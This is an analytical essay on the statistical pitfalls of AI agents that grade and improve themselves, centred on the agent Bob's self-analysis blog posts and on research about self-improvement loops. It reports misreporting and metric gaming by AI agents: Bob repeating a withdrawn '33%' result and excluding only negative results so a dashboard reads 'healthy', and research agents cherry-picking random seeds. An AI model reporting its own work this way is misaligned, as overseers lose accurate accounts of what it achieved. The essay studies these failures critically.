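Thirteen models are very few observations for dating a change in trend. An agent that grades dozens of its own sessions a day has far more rows of data, although they may not contain much more information. One such agent, Bob, runs on gptme, an open-source program that lets language models use a computer. Bob works on software projects around the clock and writes a public blog. Between March and May 2026, it analyzed its own telemetry in many of its posts to find out what made some sessions better than others. None of the recalculations below is Bob's, and all are approximate because the posts give summary figures but not the underlying records.

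In *Five Months of Data* (2026), Bob asked whether it was improving. Its average grade rose from 0.293 in October 2025 to 0.602 in February 2026, then fell to 0.510 in the first days of March. Bob reported a correlation of +0.819 between grade and time and concluded that its methods of improving itself worked. (The six monthly averages alone give +0.90, so Bob must have used other data for this figure.)

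Almost any series that rises for a few months correlates strongly with time, whatever the cause. Another possible cause of the rise in Bob's grades is a shift from Claude Sonnet to Claude Opus, a larger model. Bob's sessions had an average grade of 0.327 on Sonnet and 0.531 on Opus. A complete switch from Sonnet to Opus would raise the average by 0.204, nearly as much as the 0.217 rise between October and March. Bob did not report how its use of the two models changed over those months.

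Bob also tried to check whether the grade measured quality. At the time, a session's grade started at 0.3, gained 0.1 for each deliverable, such as a code change or a blog post, and lost points for unfinished work. Bob found a correlation of 0.939 between grades and the number of deliverables and took this as validation. But the grade was calculated mainly from the number of deliverables, so the two would correlate strongly even if the deliverables were worthless.

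### Momentum between sessions

In *Session Momentum*, Bob (2026) analyzed 586 graded sessions and found that good and bad ones came in runs. After a good session (a grade of at least 0.5), the next was also good 77% of the time, and after a bad one, the next was also bad 81% of the time. The lag-1 autocorrelation of the grades was 0.673. Bob concluded that quality has momentum and follows a "first-order Markov property", meaning that each session's quality depends only on the session just before it.

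Another of Bob's figures contradicts this. If each grade depended only on the one before it, the autocorrelation would fall to 0.673⁵, or 0.14, at lag 5, but Bob found that it was still above 0.6. Autocorrelation that stays this steady suggests that something affects many sessions at once.

When Bob looked at only three days of sessions, the lag-1 autocorrelation dropped to 0.153. The average grade was 0.136 on 30 March (121 sessions) and 0.675 on 2 April (69 sessions). Bob wrote that differences between whole days, due to factors such as the state of its infrastructure and which models were available, mattered more than momentum from one session to the next.

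Differences between days can produce Bob's percentages without any momentum. Suppose that half of all days are good and half are bad, that 85% of sessions are good on a good day and 10% on a bad day, and that no session affects the next. A good session will then be followed by another good one 77% of the time, and a bad session by another bad one 79% of the time.

Bob noticed the day-level swings but still advised following a good session with ambitious work and switching models or types of task during a bad run. If conditions that day cause the swings, a good session suggests a good day, and ambitious work may well go better. But switching tasks won't end an outage. Bob recommended switching because certain types of session were unusually common when a bad run ended. Triage sessions, which sort through waiting tasks, were 4.2 times as common at those points as elsewhere. Bob's percentages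 imply only about 60 such points, divided among many models and types of task. Triage would also appear to have ended a bad run if an outage happened to end during a triage session.

The effective sample size depends heavily on the assumed form of dependence between sessions. The short formula for an AR(1) series gives 586 × 0.327/1.673, or about 115 sessions, but it misses most of the persistence. The design effect is a better fit for sessions that share good and bad days. The two days that Bob described averaged 95 sessions. If every day had 95 sessions, and any two sessions on the same day had a correlation of 0.6, the design effect would be 1 + 94 × 0.6, or 57.4. The effective sample size would then be about 10, and the true standard error of the average grade would be 7.6 times the textbook value.

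The correlation of 0.6 is an assumption based on the autocorrelation at lag 5. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the effective sample size only to about 20, because 586 sessions at this rate cover little more than six days.

### The "Monday problem"

A day later, in *Session Archaeology* (2026), Bob searched a database of 16,022 sessions covering six months. Sessions averaged a grade of 0.321 on Mondays, 0.308 on Tuesdays and 0.614 on Thursdays. Because Bob works seven days a week, it suggested that unprocessed events and outdated caches pile up over the weekend and that Monday's sessions waste time clearing them. It decided to avoid complex coding on Mondays and Tuesdays. The weekend explanation does not easily account for Tuesday's average being slightly lower than Monday's.

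Bob did not say how many Mondays it had graded. Six months contain about 26, but the previous day's momentum analysis had only 586 graded sessions, perhaps a week's worth. *What Actually Works in Agent Self-Improvement* puts Bob's lifetime total at about 4,400 sessions, but it also describes how separate systems kept different counts, so even that total is uncertain.

How strongly a gap between weekdays suggests a real effect depends on the number of weeks of data. Suppose that daily averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 and that the day of the week makes no difference. With 26 weeks of data, the best and worst of the seven weekdays would typically differ by about 0.11. With three weeks they would differ by about 0.31, and with one week by about 0.54. The actual gap between Thursday and Tuesday was 0.306. A gap that large would be strong evidence of a weekday effect over 26 weeks, but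 chance alone would typically produce it over three.

The two days in the momentum post make the short version more likely. 30 March, with an average of 0.136, was a Monday, and 2 April, with 0.675, was a Thursday. Usage limits could also explain the difference, without any weekday effect. On Tuesday 31 March, Bob (2026) mentioned in *Teaching an AI to Improve Its Own Instructions* that one job was waiting for its Anthropic quota to reset on 1 April. *Managing Multiple AI Subscriptions as an Autonomous Agent* (Bob, 2026) describes how every Sonnet session failed when an account reached its weekly limit. Neither post connects these limits to the grades of 30 March, but such a shortage could lower grades on a Monday and Tuesday and be over by Thursday.

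On 9 April, Bob tested a program it used to predict session grades (*When Your Quality Predictor Is Confidently Wrong*, 2026). Bob had set the program's weights using 571 sessions and never checked them. One of the program's notes gave the historical average for Mondays as 0.136. That is exactly the average for Monday 30 March, so the figure was probably based on that day alone.

Bob compared the weights with 1,296 sessions from the latest 12 days and found large errors throughout. The supposed advantage of Thursdays fell from +0.29 to +0.053. Opus, which the program had ranked as the second-worst model, was the best in these sessions. Bob wrote that the program had "the evidentiary basis of a horoscope" and withdrew the claims.

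This correction was frank and useful, but Bob's diagnosis was incomplete. Bob blamed small samples, since most combinations of model, task and weekday had only 10 to 30 sessions. But 30 March alone had 121 sessions, which would be plenty if they were independent. The problem was that the data covered too few days. The new data have the same weakness, because a 12-day period contains at most two Thursdays, and this one again included 30 March and 2 April. The new weights were therefore still unreliable, though probably somewhat better than the old ones.

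Mixing up days and sessions may also explain Bob's "warm-up effect". The first sessions of the day averaged a grade of 0.472, the second and third averaged 0.61 to 0.62, and grades then declined slowly through the day. But only busy days have a hundredth session, and 30 March was both busy and bad, so the averages for late sessions come from a different set of days than the averages for early ones. Bob could have avoided this by comparing early and late sessions within the same days.

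### Lessons and types of session

Bob keeps a library of short instructions it calls lessons, such as "use absolute paths for workspace files". When words in a session match a lesson's keywords, the software adds that lesson to the model's instructions. Bob also uses the grades to choose lessons and models automatically, as *Thompson Sampling for Agent Session Management* describes.

To see which lessons helped, Bob took the average grade of sessions that included a lesson and subtracted the average of those that didn't. It called this leave-one-out analysis, although it never reran a session with the lesson left out. Its first attempt, *Do Your Agent's Lessons Actually Help?*, covered 513 sessions and found that some sensible lessons seemed to do harm. Sessions with a lesson about verifying external actions scored 0.10 lower than those without it (p < 0.001).

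In *When Helpful Lessons Look Harmful*, Bob identified the main reason the analysis had flagged 16 lessons as harmful. Nearly all of them appeared in sessions spent responding to code reviews, failed tests or notifications. Such sessions get low grades with or without the lesson because they produce little new work, so the type of session is a confounder.

The bias can be as large as the effects Bob found. In *Not All Sessions Are Equal* (Bob, 2026), strategic planning sessions averaged a grade of 0.567 and triage sessions 0.328. If the two types were equally common, and a lesson with no effect appeared in 60% of triage sessions and 10% of strategic ones, sessions with the lesson would average 0.36 and those without it 0.49. The lesson would seem to lower grades by 0.13.

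In Bob's first analysis, comparing sessions of the same type reduced the apparent harm by 30% to 60%. *Why Your Recovery Lessons Look Harmful* (Bob, 2026) gives one reason some of the apparent harm remained. Some lessons have error messages as keywords, such as a report that an automatic merge has failed, so they appear in sessions that are already in trouble. Comparing coding sessions only with other coding sessions doesn't solve this, because a coding session with a failed merge is harder than one without.

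Bob worked this out before deleting any of the 16 lessons, despite p-values below 0.001. Both kinds of bias can also make a useless lesson look good. A lesson that appears mostly in strategic sessions will seem to raise grades, and so will one whose keywords appear only when work is going well.

### Stars and changes of sign

In *Which Lessons Actually Help AI Agents?*, Bob (2026) analyzed 812 sessions containing 135 different lessons, divided the sessions into three or four periods, and starred each result with a p-value below 0.1. If no lesson had any effect, testing all 135 in every period would produce about 40 stars by chance with three periods and about 54 with four. Half of these false stars would mark lessons that seemed helpful.

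Bob gave most weight to lessons that had stars in several periods, which is a reasonable safeguard against chance. If the p-values were valid and the periods independent, only about one of 135 useless lessons would look significantly helpful in at least two of three periods.

An effect that repeats across periods can still be due to confounding, though. A lesson on how to word commit messages (the notes that accompany saved code changes) had significant effects of +0.300, +0.134 and +0.171 in three successive periods. One of the lesson's keywords was "commit message", so the lesson tended to appear in sessions that had work to save, and Bob's grades were higher for sessions that saved work. That would produce a positive effect in every period even if nobody followed the lesson. Bob thought the effect arose because writing clear messages encourages clear thinking.

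The largest effect, +0.402, was for a newer lesson about failing tests and came from 203 sessions in the latest four days. Bob's average grade could change by 0.5 within a few days, so four days is a very short record.

Some results that Bob published on the same day contradicted each other. On 17 March, *What 693 Sessions Taught Us About Which Lessons Actually Help* reported an effect of +0.182, with three stars, for a lesson on preparing files for a commit. Bob called the data decisive and added the lesson to a standard set of instructions. The post on recovery lessons, published that day and based on 308 sessions, reported an effect of −0.153 (p = 0.015) for the same lesson. There, Bob attributed the negative sign to confounding.

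A lesson called "progress-despite-blockers" lists ways to find useful work when the main tasks can't proceed. Bob's estimates for it changed completely within a month.

| Date | Sessions analyzed | Apparent effect on grade | Bob's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March | 577 | +0.305 | The lesson helps |
| 17 March | 693 | +0.256 | The lesson helps |
| 31 March | 1,353 | +0.111, or −0.021 within session types | It appears in productive sessions |
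| 9 April | 1,652 | Roughly −0.15 to −0.28 | It appears in blocked, difficult sessions |

The first estimate was 5.17 standard errors from zero, which would be very strong evidence if the sessions were independent. But the lesson appeared in only 11% of them, or about 63. Tasks tend to stay blocked for days, so those sessions probably came in groups. A design effect of 7 would reduce 5.17 to 1.95, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance.

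On 15 March Bob called this lesson its most helpful in *Leave-One-Out Analysis* (2026), and in *Which Agent Lessons Actually Work?* (2026) Bob concluded that lessons about how to think beat lessons about tools "by roughly 3x". But the lesson's keywords included "all tasks blocked", which is a sign of trouble, as are the error messages that Bob later treated as grounds for doubt. The analysis of 31 March was an exception, because Bob questioned a positive result and called it "pure selection bias". Nine days later the effect was negative, and Bob gave nearly the opposite account of when the lesson appears. Either account may have been true of its period, but an explanation that Bob chooses after seeing whether the effect is positive or negative can't count as evidence for that effect.

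Bob also applied the rule for very common lessons inconsistently. According to the post on recovery lessons, the analysis would flag any lesson in more than 30% of sessions as probably confounded, but the post listed two lessons with match rates of 40% and 43% among the "genuinely helpful" ones.

### Excluding only the negative lessons

By 8 April, Bob's analysis was reporting 23 significantly harmful lessons. Bob (2026), in *23 Harmful Lessons. Actually 2*, added a program that checked each of them for four reasons to distrust the result:

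- The lesson's file no longer existed (10 lessons).
- Its keywords identified a complicated kind of work (4 lessons).
- It appeared in more than 80% of sessions, leaving few for comparison (3 lessons).
- It appeared mostly in monitoring or debugging sessions (4 lessons).

This left two. Bob's dashboard used a broader definition of harm, and its count of harmful lessons fell from 45 to 13. Bob labelled the other 32 as confounded.

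The next day, in *Fixing the Lesson Saved the Lesson, But Broke the Dashboard* (2026), Bob examined the average effect of all its lessons. The average was +0.002, which triggered a warning that the lesson system had become less effective. When Bob left out the 32 confounded lessons, the average rose to +0.060 and the dashboard changed to "healthy". Bob concluded that the lessons had been helping all along.

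Each of the four reasons makes sense but applies equally to lessons with positive effects. A deleted lesson, for example, is just as irrelevant if it looks helpful as if it looks harmful. According to Bob's description, the program checked lessons already flagged as harmful, and all 32 exclusions came from the 45 harmful ones. If the average covered about 135 lessons, a number Bob did not give, the excluded lessons must have had a mean effect of about −0.18.

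Removing the lowest results from a set raises its average, even when the results are only noise. Suppose that 135 lessons have no effect, and that their estimated effects are noise with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.15. After the lowest 32 are removed, the rest average about +0.06, which is the figure on Bob's dashboard. Removing the highest 32 as well would bring the average back to about zero.

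The increase from +0.002 to +0.060 is not evidence that Bob's lessons help, because useless lessons would have produced it too. It does not show that the lessons are useless either, and the excluded estimates probably were too low, for the reasons Bob gave. A fair analysis would apply the four rules to every lesson without looking at its effect, then take the average.

*How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (Bob, 20 April 2026) tested 144 lessons on 2,058 sessions and reported that 31 were significantly helpful and none were genuinely harmful. With valid p-values, chance alone would produce only three or four helpful results at the 5% level, so the number of tests does not explain a count of 31. Dependence and confounding are more likely explanations for any excess. Bob gave reasons for disregarding the lessons with negative effects, including two whose files no longer existed, but did not report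 a similar check on the 31 helpful ones.

The average grade in Bob's lesson analyses also rose, from 0.140 in mid-March to 0.501 on 20 April. The week before, Bob had changed the model that graded its sessions, and it warned that grades from before and after the change were not comparable. A lesson that appears mainly in later sessions will seem helpful in any analysis that combines the two periods, even if the analysis controls for session type.

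### Faults in the record that Bob found

Bob was much better at finding errors in how the record was made. *30% of My Sessions Were Lying to Me* (Bob, 2026) began with a few sessions that had high grades but were labelled as having done no useful work. The labelling program looked for code changes made since the session began, but it read the start time from a file that all sessions shared. When sessions overlapped, the newer one overwrote the start time, an error that no statistical correction would have detected. Bob relabelled 476 of 1,763 sessions, and the share labelled productive rose from 32.4% to 59.4%.

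*When Your Learning System Forgets to Learn* (Bob, 2026) describes a missing connection that kept grades from reaching the program that chose lessons. The program had run for 87 sessions without any grades, while every visible part of it seemed to work. Bob found the problem because the total reward for all 105 lessons was exactly zero.

Two posts from 9 May deal with comparisons before and after a change. In *When the flag flips mid-wave*, Bob (2026) wanted to test a new feature that gave each session a map of its code. Four relevant sessions seemed to have run with the feature because the record stored the time when each session ended. All four had started before Bob switched the feature on, so none had run with it. In *The Lookback Window Trap* (2026), a dashboard showed that 51% of sessions had failed to record what they had learned. This was a seven-day average that included sessions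 from before Bob fixed the cause two days earlier. The rate for the two days since the fix was 2%.

Bob also found that model choice confounded a comparison of harnesses, the programs that run a model in a loop and give it tools. According to *Confounded Experiments in Agent Evaluation* (Bob, 2026), sessions in Claude Code averaged a grade of 0.615, and those in gptme averaged 0.553. But Claude Code often ran Opus, while gptme mostly ran cheaper models. Among sessions that used Sonnet-level models, gptme scored higher, at 0.588 compared with 0.555 for Claude Code.

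In the same post, Bob made a confounded comparison without noticing. It suspected the grader of bias because criticism about revenue appeared in 69% of low-grade gptme sessions and only 10% of high-grade Claude Code sessions. Low-grade sessions attract more criticism in any harness. To test for bias, Bob needed to compare sessions with similar grades or similar work.

In May Bob discovered that monitoring sessions got low grades partly because of the grading formula. A session that checked for problems, correctly found none and stopped got 0.25, the same as a session that tried to produce something and failed. Bob raised the grade for correctly finding no problems to 0.35. It had partly mistaken a fault in the formula for a difference in difficulty between types of session.

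However, the post's title, *818 Sessions Penalized for Doing Nothing Wrong* (2026), is an overstatement. The 818 sessions each lasted less than a minute, and their average grade was 0.14. A clean check got 0.25 and a session that did nothing got 0.10. If no session scored below 0.10, at most about a quarter of the 818 can have been clean checks.

### Two experiments

Bob's best evidence came from an experiment with random assignment. Bob had been giving Opus much more background material than Sonnet, including longer journals and more project history, so it couldn't separate the effect of the material from the effect of the model. *Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* (2026) describes how Bob began randomly assigning 30% of Opus sessions to the shorter version of the material.

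*We Tested 1M Context on 143 Agent Sessions. The Result Was Null* reports that sessions with more material had an average grade of 0.641, compared with 0.561 for the rest. Bob then found that 20 sessions in the second group had not been randomly assigned. They had used GPT-5.4, which averaged 0.417 on this work. Without them, the averages were 0.641 and 0.646, and Bob dropped its plan to use more material everywhere.

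The result doesn't rule out a benefit, because only 27 randomized sessions had the shorter version. If grades had a standard deviation of 0.2, the margin of error for the difference would be about ±0.09, so a real benefit of 0.08, the size of the original gap, would still be possible.

Bob's stopping rule could also have produced a false positive, because testing the data repeatedly until a result is significant makes a chance finding more likely. In an interim post, *More Context, More Output — Not More Quality* (2026), Bob analyzed 65 sessions and promised an update when the results reached statistical significance. Bob stopped two days later and had found no effect, so the rule did not lead to a false positive.

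Bob (2026), in *When More Context Makes You Worse*, then used the unrandomized comparisons of lessons to decide what to try instead, which is harder to defend. Bob knew their limits and on 13 March had named a random test of lessons as the next step. Bob's stated objections to such a test were that 5 to 15 lessons usually appear together, that sessions differ, and that testing 133 lessons one at a time would take years. A separate coin toss for each matching lesson would answer all three objections, because each session would contribute to the tests of all its lessons at once, and other lessons and types of session would be balanced on average.

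On 7 April, Bob tested the whole library of lessons by switching it off. *Do Behavioral Lessons Actually Help?* (Bob, 2026) reported that in the morning, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 passed seven of eight test tasks both with and without lessons. Bob decided that it needed "a more sensitive instrument" and added a ninth task. That evening, Haiku passed all nine tasks with more than 130 lessons and six of nine without. *Scale Matters* (2026) presented this as a 33% improvement and explained it by saying that a few general lessons do nothing, but many specific ones make the model slower and more careful.

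Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.21 when comparing nine out of nine with six out of nine. The explanation also conflicts with the morning's results, because Bob had tried 124 of its specific lessons then and the total had not changed. Bob did warn that it had run each condition only once.

Bob repeated the test twice the next day. With or without lessons, Haiku passed eight of nine tasks in the first repeat and seven of nine in the second. Bob published the failure in *When the Breakthrough Doesn't Replicate* (2026), within a day of the original claim, and admitted that it had gone ahead with that claim because the result was exciting. It already knew that the three tasks responsible for the original difference gave erratic results. Over all three runs, Haiku passed 24 of 27 attempts with lessons and 21 of 27 without, for a p-value of about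 0.47. That p-value is uncertain because the runs used the same nine tasks. A small benefit from the lessons remains possible.

The withdrawn figure appeared again after the correction. On 11 April, in *The Six Components Every Coding Agent Needs* (2026), Bob wrote that the effect had shrunk to nearly zero by the last run, but a few paragraphs later gave the experiment's clearest finding as "130 lessons together add 33%."

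## When the agent acts on what it finds

An agent that acts on its findings changes the records it would later use to test them. Bob used its grades to decide which models, lessons and kinds of work to try next, so its later records partly reflected its earlier conclusions. Even sensible ways of using grades can make useless changes look effective and good options look poor.

### The best of 40 runs

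Suppose an agent tries 40 versions of its prompt, each in 100 independent sessions, and the wording makes no difference. Under every version, session grades have a long-run mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.20, so each version's average has a standard error of 0.02. The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 2.16 standard deviations above the mean, so the agent should expect its best version to score 0.70 + 2.16 × 0.02, or about 0.743. If the agent tested that version as though it were the only one it had tried, a gain of 0.043 would have a p-value of about 0.03. With only 10 sessions per version, the expected false gain would be 0.14.

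Usually the versions do differ a little. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let s be the standard deviation of the versions' true grades and e the standard error of each measured grade. The winner's expected lead over the average version is

κ√(s² + e²)

where κ is 2.16 for 40 versions, 1.77 for 16 and 1.03 for four. Only a share s²/(s² + e²) of that lead is real. If s and e are both 0.02, the winner leads by 0.061 and half of the lead disappears when it runs again. Choosing the winner was still the right decision, but its winning score is a poor forecast.

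Accepting a change only if it scores better adds to the bias. If a change lowers the true grade by 0.02, and the standard error of the measured difference is also 0.02, the change will look like an improvement 16% of the time. In those cases it will seem to raise the grade by about 0.01 on average.

*Build, Don't Play* (2026) describes research agents that developed a program for the card game Hearthstone Battlegrounds. It reports that the best of many saved versions gained 1.2 to 2.1 points on the random seeds used to choose it and lost 0.7 points on new ones.

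### Repairs that follow bad days

Agents tend to change things after something goes wrong. Suppose an agent's daily average grade has a long-run mean of 0.60, a standard deviation of 0.15 and an autocorrelation of 0.5. After a day at 0.30, the expected grade is 0.45 the next day, 0.525 the day after, and almost 0.60 within a week. If the agent rewrites its instructions after the bad day, the rewrite will seem, on average, to have raised the grade by 0.15 the next day and by almost 0.30 within a week, even if it had no effect.

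When an agent makes a repair after an unusually bad day, its results will probably improve even if the repair does nothing. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual values to be followed by more ordinary ones. Autocorrelation makes the recovery gradual, so a useless repair looks better the longer the agent waits to judge it. Bob's average grade rose from 0.136 on 30 March to 0.675 three days later, and almost any change made in between would have seemed to work. A placebo test on earlier bad days, after which the agent changed nothing, would show how much recovery to expect without a repair.

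Frequent repairs can also make results less stable. If daily results scatter independently around a target, and the agent responds to each deviation with an equal and opposite adjustment, each result will differ from the target by the new deviation minus the previous one, which doubles the variance.

CLAI's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a more extreme case from clinical research. An agent repeatedly refined its own method for detecting symptoms, and the share of true cases it found swung between 100% and zero, most severely for rare symptoms. Adding a second agent to correct the first made the swings worse, but letting the process finish and then picking the best iteration prevented the collapse. Picking the best iteration can therefore be a good way to choose a method, even though, as with the 40 prompts, the winning score overstates how well the method will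 work.

### Options that start badly

An agent that gives more work to whatever has done well so far also biases its averages. Suppose it tests many new instructions, each with a true success rate of 0.5. It drops any instruction that fails in its first session and tries the others nine more times. The dropped instructions keep an average of 0, and the others have an expected average of (1 + 9 × 0.5)/10, or 0.55. Half the instructions are expected to fall in each group, so the expected average across all of them is 0.275 rather than 0.5.

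An option's average is biased low because options that do well early by chance get more sessions, which bring their averages back toward the true value, while options that do badly by chance get fewer, so their averages stay too low. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves this for a broad class of selection rules and extends the result to Thompson sampling.

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is the rule behind several of Bob's selectors. It rarely abandons an option completely. A common version for grades between 0 and 1 works like this:

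1. Keep two totals for each option, a and b, both starting at 1.
2. Before each session, draw a random number for each option from a Beta distribution with that option's a and b. The draws fall between 0 and 1 and have a mean of a/(a + b).
3. Use the option with the highest draw.
4. Add the session's grade to that option's a, and 1 minus the grade to its b. A grade of 0.7 adds 0.7 to a and 0.3 to b.
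5. Repeat for the next session.

The distribution narrows as the totals grow. With an average grade of 0.5, the draws have a standard deviation of 0.22 after two sessions and 0.05 after 98. An option with few sessions therefore gets a high draw now and then, so the agent may choose it again.

However, these steps count every session as independent evidence. If sessions on the same day tend to succeed or fail together, the distributions narrow too fast and the agent gives up too early on options it happened to try on bad days.

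### Bob's choice of harness

One of Bob's selectors used Thompson sampling to choose between two harnesses, Claude Code and gptme. It came to favour Claude Code, whose higher average grade came mainly from running a stronger model. Bob gave these average grades in May 2026, with the number of sessions in brackets:

| Models | Claude Code | gptme |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 0.650 (1,249) | not listed |
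| Sonnet level | 0.555 (738) | 0.588 (241) |
| Cheaper models | not listed | 0.543 (786) |

Opus ran 63% of the Claude Code sessions in this table, although Bob's text puts the share at almost 35%.

With these totals, a selector following the five steps above would choose gptme for about one session in 1,900. If dependence between sessions cut the effective sample size to a twentieth, the selector would choose gptme for nearly one in four. More gptme sessions would not have corrected the comparison, though, because most of them would have run on cheaper models too.

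Bob's solution was to keep a separate Beta distribution for each combination of harness and model level. At the time of the post, Bob had added the split to its reports but not yet to the selector. Only the Sonnet level allows a direct comparison between harnesses, and gptme's lead there is weak evidence. If grades have a standard deviation of 0.2, the lead of 0.033 is about 2.2 standard errors when sessions are independent, and fewer when sessions on the same day tend to get similar grades.

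### Lessons for hard sessions

Another selector chose which lessons to add to Bob's instructions. Some lessons, such as one on resolving conflicts between two versions of a file, were meant for sessions already in trouble. Bob realized that the low grades of those sessions would train the selector to leave these lessons out.

Suppose one session in ten has such a conflict. These sessions average 0.4 with the lesson and 0.3 without it, and all other sessions average 0.6. The lesson helps, but the selector suppresses it because sessions with the lesson average only 0.4. Grades in the hard sessions then fall to 0.3. Bob's overall average falls by only 0.01, which is too small to notice.

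Bob proposed a minimum probability of selecting each of these lessons. That would keep them in use, but it would not fix the comparison with easier sessions. The selector should compare only sessions that matched a lesson's keywords, and a coin toss should decide which of those sessions receive the lesson.

Bob's selector for types of work had a different fault. It recommended a category, such as writing or coding, and credited the session's grade to that category even when Bob had worked on something else. In 10 of the latest 20 sessions, the selector had recommended writing ("content") and Bob had worked on code or infrastructure. Bob concluded that writing was getting credit for good coding sessions, and changed the program to credit the work actually done (Bob, 2026, *When Your Learning System Learns the Wrong Lesson*).

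The change makes sense for measuring how well writing sessions go. But the selector controls only the recommendation, and the old method measured what happened after a recommendation to write. Under the new method, if Bob switches to code whenever a writing task looks difficult, the remaining writing sessions will be the easy ones, and writing will look better than it is.

### Loops that keep every improvement

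In 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an agent edits a program, runs it, and keeps the edit if the score improves. Critics objected that AI companies had long used similar loops, known as AutoML (Fortune, 2026), although those don't use an agent that can read papers and form hypotheses. *Auto-research*, by adlrocha, reports that the agent's edits reduced the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some gains from one session did not recur in the next, and Karpathy called them "fragile".

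A loop like this repeats the selection problem of the 40 prompts at every step. Hu and Tang measured the effect by having small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions and kept the best if it beat the current one on a fixed set of test questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 other questions not used in the selection. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on the test questions than on the other 600. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

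The overstatement was especially misleading when there was little left to improve. In a further experiment that started from good instructions, the reported gains from loops with 16 questions were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks, while real accuracy changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points.

One remedy is to require stronger evidence before each change. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) used a betting test like the one for always-valid p-values, with the same $1 stake and $20 threshold. It bets only on questions that either the old or the new version gets right, but not both. A win for the new version multiplies the money by 1.5, and a loss halves it. In runs where no real gain was available, the agent adopted 13 to 21 changes per run under the usual rule, 72% to 100% of them false improvements, and almost none under the betting test.

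Such a strict test also rejects real improvements. Seven straight wins bring the bettor only to $17, so a test that uses each of 40 questions once would reject a version that corrects seven answers and spoils none, a gain of 17.5 percentage points. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules over whole runs and found that none reliably beat the usual one. On one task, using a conventional test at the 5% level lost 7.4 points of real improvement for one model and 12.3 for another.

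The usual rule may also become stricter after a lucky win. In the example of the 40 prompts, the winner has a recorded grade of 0.743 and a true grade of 0.70. A later version with a true grade of 0.72 would be a real improvement, but it would fail to beat the recorded grade about seven times in eight. Hu and Tang found a pattern consistent with this effect, which they call lock-in, but did not isolate its cause.

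Measuring the gain separately worked better. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7, which is still too large to confirm a small gain. This took about a tenth as much scoring as the loop's own evaluations.

Other loops try to measure how much scores vary by chance. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a gain larger than two standard deviations of the score's random variation and repeats the run for anything smaller. Both the old and the new score are noisy, so a useless change still has about an 8% chance of passing that threshold. Prime Intellect describes a model-training contest that also requires results to exceed a noise threshold, so that entrants can't win with a lucky random seed.

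In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe Anthropic research agents that looked for ways to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. The agents could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. In an extreme case, an agent decided on its own to try many random seeds, keep the best model and use it to train the next generation. The agents also had good ideas, but these did not always transfer. Of two ideas tried on new datasets, one worked for both mathematics and coding and the other only for mathematics. A third test, on Anthropic's production systems, gave a gain of 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

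An engineer can estimate the noise by running an unchanged model through the same loop. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on 200 mathematics problems, in which the model appeared to learn six and forget nine. One such check isn't enough, because under a stricter definition of learning, a single comparison of the unchanged model with itself showed no false gains, but 110 comparisons showed a false-gain rate of 5.8%.

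Task order can also matter. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) tested agents that save notes from one task to the next. With the tasks in random order, performance fell by 4.5% instead of rising by the expected 1.5%.

### Gains that survived a later holdout

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026), Minchul Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tried the loop on a forecasting problem. An agent combined 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one, a task where a simple average is known to be hard to beat. The agent could edit only one program, and a fixed evaluator scored its forecasts for 65 quarters from late 2000 to 2016. Across three separate runs, the agent made 661 attempts and kept 149 of them as improvements.

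After the search, Shin collected data for 2017 to 2025 and scored each run's final method once on this holdout period. The table gives the typical size of the errors (the root mean square) divided by that of the simple average, so a value below 1 means smaller errors than the simple average.

| Run | Attempts | Kept | Search period | Holdout | Holdout without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 232 | 42 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
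| 2 | 228 | 61 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 201 | 46 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Runs 1 and 2 kept about two-fifths of their improvement over the simple average and beat the best methods in the earlier study that Shin started from. Run 3 did worse than the simple average, although its search scores were better than Run 1's.

Most of Run 2's advantage came from one component, which subtracts 80% of the combined forecast's latest error. Without this component, the holdout ratio was 0.990. Forecast errors tend to persist, so here the agent used autocorrelation to improve the forecast.

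However, the holdout is small. The p-values for Runs 1 and 2 were 0.18 and 0.13. The pandemic year 2020 accounts for about 87% of the simple average's squared error, so the main holdout column depends largely on four quarters. When Shin rebuilt the data from current sources, the ratio for Run 3 improved from 1.089 to 0.962, but Run 3 was still about 20% worse than the simple average when 2020 was excluded.

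The agent's language model may also have learned about the economy of 2017 to 2025 during its training, even though the data were not in its files. A holdout works only once. If the agent sees the result, revises its method and tries again, the holdout becomes part of the search.

### Noise, overfitting and short descriptions

A gain can disappear because the agent overfitted, meaning its method exploits peculiarities of the examples used for scoring. It can also disappear because the scores were noisy and the agent kept a method that scored well by chance.

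Earlier research agents often got worse the longer they searched, and researchers blamed overfitting. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (*AIRA2*, 2026) argue that the cause was noise in the scoring. They ran agents on data-science competitions and reproduced the decline when the agents scored their own work, using examples that could change from one attempt to the next. They then fixed the scoring examples, hid the answers and moved the scoring outside the agents' control. This raised the agents' average percentile rank by 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, and the agents kept improving.

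Hambardzumyan and colleagues also chose the final solution in two ways, using either the examples that had guided the search or unseen ones. If the agents had overfitted, using the search examples should have led to clearly worse choices, but the difference was small. This is good evidence against serious overfitting in these runs. It does not show that noise caused the whole 18.4-point difference, because the new procedure also prevented scoring bugs, some of which had produced perfect scores. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more computing power.

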